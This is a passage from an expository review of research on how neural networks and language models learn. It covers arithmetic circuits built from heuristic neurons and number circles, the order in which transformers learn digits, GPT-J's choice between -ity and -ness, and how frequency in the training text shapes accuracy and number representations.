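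When rare cases contradict a wrong rule, rebalancing can help a network find a better one. Bayat and colleagues emphasized training examples that a network gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. The method needs correct labels, because it would also emphasize mislabelled examples.

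Repeating a part helps learners much less with combinations that include it but are missing from the training data, as with "jump" in SCAN. Making all the parts equally common can even make learners perform worse, as it did with the rearrangements of five objects.

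## Heuristics and frequency effects in language models

Most of the networks described so far learned from data that researchers had designed. Large language models learn mainly from web text. Researchers can seldom change that text, so they usually study how a trained model produces its answers. Arithmetic suits this kind of study because the correct rule is simple and every answer is either right or wrong.

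### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues examined four open models: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Each problem consisted of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign. The models read each number and gave each answer as a single unit, so the whole calculation took place in one pass through the network, without written steps.

To find the components that did the work, the researchers ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the component matters, the swap should make 158 less probable or 38 more probable. With P for the probabilities before the swap and P* for those after it, the effect is

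½ · [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 60%, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, so the effect is their average, 1.25.

The smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, needed very little of its attention mechanism for arithmetic. An attention layer has many "heads", each of which can copy information from one position to another. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 were enough for multiplication. These heads bring information about the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network calculate the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance.

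Only about 200 neurons (the individual units of a layer), or roughly 1.5%, had to keep their normal activity in each of these feedforward layers. Most of them respond to a recognizable pattern. Some are active when one of the numbers or the result falls in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder after division. Others respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 at the end, or to two equal numbers.

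Nikankin and colleagues drew up this list by looking at the neurons, then checked each neuron against it automatically. A neuron counted as a heuristic if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly fitted a pattern on the list. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons were heuristics. The researchers acknowledge that the list reflects patterns people find easy to recognize. Another list might divide up the same neurons differently.

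### Five votes for one answer

Suppose five such neurons respond to 147 + 85, and each adds the same amount to the score of every number that fits its pattern. The table shows what they add to the scores of some possible answers.

| Answer | From 200 to 250 | From 220 to 250 | Tens digit is 3 | Remainder 2 after dividing by 5 | Divisible by 4 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
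| 236 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 237 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 212 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 132 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 232 gets all five votes, and no number outside the table gets more than three. A language model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so each extra vote multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor. If each vote adds 2 points to an answer's score, 232 is about 7.4 times as probable as 236 or 237.

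The votes overlap, so losing one does not always change the answer. The right answer still leads by a vote without the neuron for 200 to 250, but it ties with 237 without the one for multiples of 4. This fits the results of silencing all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the type applied to, and by less on other problems. Silencing the neurons that matched a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than silencing the same number of heuristic neurons that did not.

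Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors. But the neurons' total boost to the right answer was smaller on those problems. In the example, the neuron for multiples of 4 might fail to respond to 147 + 85.

The researchers used Pythia-6.9B to study how the heuristics develop because saved copies from different stages of its training are public. They examined copies from update 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at update 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the heuristics that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all heuristics. Silencing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage,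 so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, though one could have existed before update 23,000. Even after training, Pythia solved only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions with numbers up to 300, compared with 97% and 96% for the smaller Llama model.

### Numbers on circles

Other researchers have found more organization in the same kinds of model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a has the position

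(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

The main circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 17 and 27 are in the same place on the circle with period 10, but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100.

Nine values can describe a number in this way, one for its size and two for its position on each of four circles. To test whether GPT-J used these values, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its representation of that number with the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 points. A representation rebuilt from the nine values alone raised it by 7.21 points, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary that also used nine values. However, the standard summary did better for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation.

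Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining rotations, much like the small transformers that learned modular addition as if on a clock. Trigonometry makes this possible, because

cos(a + b) = cos(a) · cos(b) − sin(a) · sin(b)

Researchers identified layers in GPT-J that build a representation of the sum and later layers that turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, so the formula remains a hypothesis about how the model computes the sum.

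Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to do the addition in questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. It does this even though its representations of the months form a circle, so it could have moved six places round the circle instead.

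Twenty-eight neurons in one layer do most of that layer's addition, and the model uses them for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups that match circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the result, works through 6 + 8. On the circle with period 2, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0. With period 5, it is 1 + 3 = 4, and with period 10, it is 6 + 8 = 14, which wraps around to 4. The network does these small sums in parallel, and only one number in its range fits the positions on all the circles.

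Silencing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer only reduced it to 86%. The researchers also copied the internal result of a month question into an addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum they had predicted, such as 14 for six months after August, or that sum plus 100. This often worked even when the model had named the wrong month, so in those cases it had added correctly but made a mistake in converting the sum to a month.

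### Digits and rough size

A third account is that models process each digit position separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 and other models whose activity depended on one digit position. While the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the last-digit neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, with the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

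In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, swaps of this kind produced the exact expected answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the last digit, 33% when they targeted the tens digit and 68.5% when they targeted the hundreds digit. These groups of neurons are far larger than the set of 28. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one group. The main experiments also used problems with no carrying, where the digits are independent.

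Baeumel and colleagues also cite work that found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. One path estimates the size of the answer and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first gives something near 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the difference between the two accounts comes from whether they describe single neurons or groups. In the first account, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 counts as a heuristic. Feucht and colleagues treat such a neuron as part of a group that together marks the sum's position on the circle with period 5. Each neuron covers part of the circle, and the group covers every remainder. Neurons that look like separate heuristics can therefore be parts of one general calculation.

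The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the answer's last digit. A hundred numbers below 1,000 end in 2, so the model also needs an estimate of the answer's size, accurate to within about 5, to choose 232. Larger circles, range neurons or the rough-size path could provide this estimate. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their set of 28 neurons leaves out some with long periods, because most of the accuracy lost with this set was on sums of two large numbers.

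Researchers still disagree about how well the parts fit together. Nikankin and colleagues see the circles as part of a larger mixture and describe the heuristics as unrelated. Their evidence covers all four operations, while the strongest evidence for the circles comes from addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods in a model. Older models also fall well short of a rule that works in every case. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in the study with numbers below 100 but 23% in the one with numbers up to 300, although the two teams also worded their prompts differently.

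### Learning the first digit first

The order in which a network learns the parts of a calculation can also affect how well it combines them. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000, reading and writing one digit at a time. People who add in columns start at the right, because they need to know what to carry. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first.

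Because the numbers were uniformly distributed, correlations rather than frequency explain the order in which the network learned the digits of the sum. If one of the four numbers ends in 8 and the others are random, the last digit of the sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the network cannot learn it by looking at one number at a time. But if the network can already compute the carry, and the last column carries nothing, the last digit must be 8 or 9. The network can learn the thousands digit without the carry, because a number with a high first digit makes a large total more likely.

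To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The networks then barely learned the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of updates. The result was the same when they left the answers correct but did not train the networks on the thousands digit. This resembles the task with hidden signs, where knowing the common skills made problems with rare skills informative, except that here the high digits get learning started and no skew is necessary.

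When a network learns several parts of a task at once, the parts can interfere with each other. Networks that learned to sort four numbers sometimes returned numbers that were not on the list. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a network might write 6582 and 6689, with the last digits exchanged. Such errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when the second and last digits gave opposite orders, as they do here, and in 3.6% when they gave the same order. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern "shattered compositionality".

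Larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters, still learned addition from the highest digit to the lowest, as did a billion-parameter language model that the researchers fine-tuned on addition. Training on written working changed the order in which the digits were learned, but did not produce the order people use.

The researchers also gave ten open language models 50 school-style word problems about adding up quantities and lengthened each problem by one to six clauses. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew, and they often left out a term or counted one twice. These errors resemble the mixing of parts in the small networks, but the decline does not show that the cause is the same, because any method has more chances to make a mistake in a longer sum.

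### New nouns in -ity and -ness

Word formation allows a more direct comparison of rules with stored examples. English adjectives in "-able" nearly always form nouns with "-ity" ("available", "availability"), and those in "-ish" use "-ness" ("selfish", "selfishness"), but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings and recorded whether GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the "-ity" or the "-ness" noun.

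They then fitted two models from psychology and linguistics to the Pile, the public collection of text that GPT-J had learned from. One searches for rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other is the GCM, an exemplar model. Each model had one version that counted types and another that counted tokens.

The models' predictions can differ, as they do for the invented adjective "pepulative". Both rule models predict "pepulativity". An exemplar model that counts types does too, because known adjectives in "-lative" form 88 nouns with "-ity" and 27 with "-ness". But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times, so an exemplar model that counts tokens predicts "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did.

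All four models made the same predictions for "-able" and "-ish", so only the variable endings can distinguish them. The table shows how often each model matched GPT-J's choices on those endings, and how often each matched the majority of 22 native speakers.

| Model | GPT-J, -ive | GPT-J, -ous | People, -ive | People, -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, counting types | 65.8% | 65.7% | 72% | 56% |
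| Rules, counting tokens | 66.2% | 61.3% | 68% | 52% |
| Exemplars, counting types | 62.2% | 61.0% | 76% | 64% |
| Exemplars, counting tokens | 68.8% | 70.3% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | | | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | | | 44% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counts tokens agreed best with GPT-J. For words ending in "-ous", its lead over the other three models was statistically significant, but for words ending in "-ive", it did not significantly outperform the rule model that counts tokens. The case for exemplars over rules therefore depends mostly on the 50 invented words ending in "-ous".

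Hofmann and colleagues found further evidence in real words. For adjectives with only one of the two nouns in the Pile, they measured how strongly GPT-J favoured that noun over the missing one. Its preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those with ten or fewer occurrences, even for adjectives ending in "-ish", where a rule would be enough. Frequency also had a larger effect for endings that vary more in which noun they take. They conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of these endings.

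That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A learner that, like ATRIUM, combines a rule with memory for individual words would also be more confident about frequent words. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores information about particular nouns, but GPT-J could also be using a rule.

People's choices most resembled those of the exemplar model that counts types, but its lead over the corresponding rule model was only two words out of 50 for "-ive" and four for "-ous". The difference between people and language models is clearer. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of speakers less often than chance, and its choices fitted the models that count tokens better than those that count types. The human results match the view of Bybee and others that types matter more than tokens when people extend a pattern.

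People find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. Across more than 19,000 English words, the logarithm of a word's frequency explained 37% of the variation in people's familiarity ratings but 75% of the variation in the probabilities GPT-J assigned. Among rare words, those with recognizable parts seemed more familiar to people, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities than words without such parts.

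### Common and rare problems

Frequency also affects how well language models solve problems. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues compared the accuracy of several models on numerical tasks with how often the numbers occurred in the Pile. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Frequent numbers tend to be small, so easier arithmetic may explain part of the difference.

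Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2024. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a model that applied only the procedure would do equally well on both. Partly guessing likely text would produce this difference.

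Those results came from models without long training in written reasoning. Later in 2024, the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the answer was probable. More reasoning also helped the language models that Russin and colleagues tested with reversed facts.

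A model that writes out its steps has less to compute in a single pass. To add 147 and 85 in columns, it can write 7 + 5 = 12, then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, then 1 + 1 = 2. Each step uses small numbers that are common in text, and the written digits hold the intermediate results. The heuristics or circles only have to be reliable for these small sums. The model as a whole follows a rule that works for numbers of any length, provided it copies the digits correctly and keeps track of the column.

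The arithmetic studies examined answers given in one pass, mostly by models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The heuristics found in these older models show one way a network can calculate. They do not limit what a larger model can do with written reasoning, checking and outside tools, and current models solve research-level mathematics.

### What the text contributes

Most of these studies compared items within a trained model without changing the training text, so they cannot show that the text's skew caused the heuristics. Frequent words and numbers also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as length and meaning.

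In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the training text. They began with the finding that many language models, including Llama 4 and other models from 2025, represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in web text, probably because people use round numbers so much. A repeating pattern inside a model might therefore reflect only the frequency of the numbers.

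Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same web text, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the network's representation of the number. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The accuracies below are calculated from the chance-corrected scores they report.

| Change to the text | Accuracy for the last digit |
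|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| At most eight numbers in each training sequence | 79.5% |
| At most one number in each training sequence | 50.5% |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 35.9% |
| Every number redrawn at random according to its frequency | about 10% |

The repeating pattern survived all these changes, even the last, which keeps only the frequencies. But with frequencies alone, the classifier could not tell the last digits apart. That required training the network on text that preserves which words and other numbers each number occurs with. This information also helped with arithmetic later, as the network trained on the original text learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers markedly faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers.

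The experiment shows that skewed frequencies are not enough to produce a useful representation of numbers. It does not show whether they help, because none of the altered texts made all numbers equally common. Web text is not essential either. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on additions of up to nine digits, the networks also developed representations from which a classifier could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When the numbers were written in base 15, the classifier could instead read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In these addition-trained networks, the structure came from the number system and from how the networks split long numbers into parts.

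The token effects in word formation need a similar test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on texts that contain the same set of words and differ only in how often words such as "manipulativeness" occur. If the copies then chose different endings for "pepulative", the difference would be due to token frequency.
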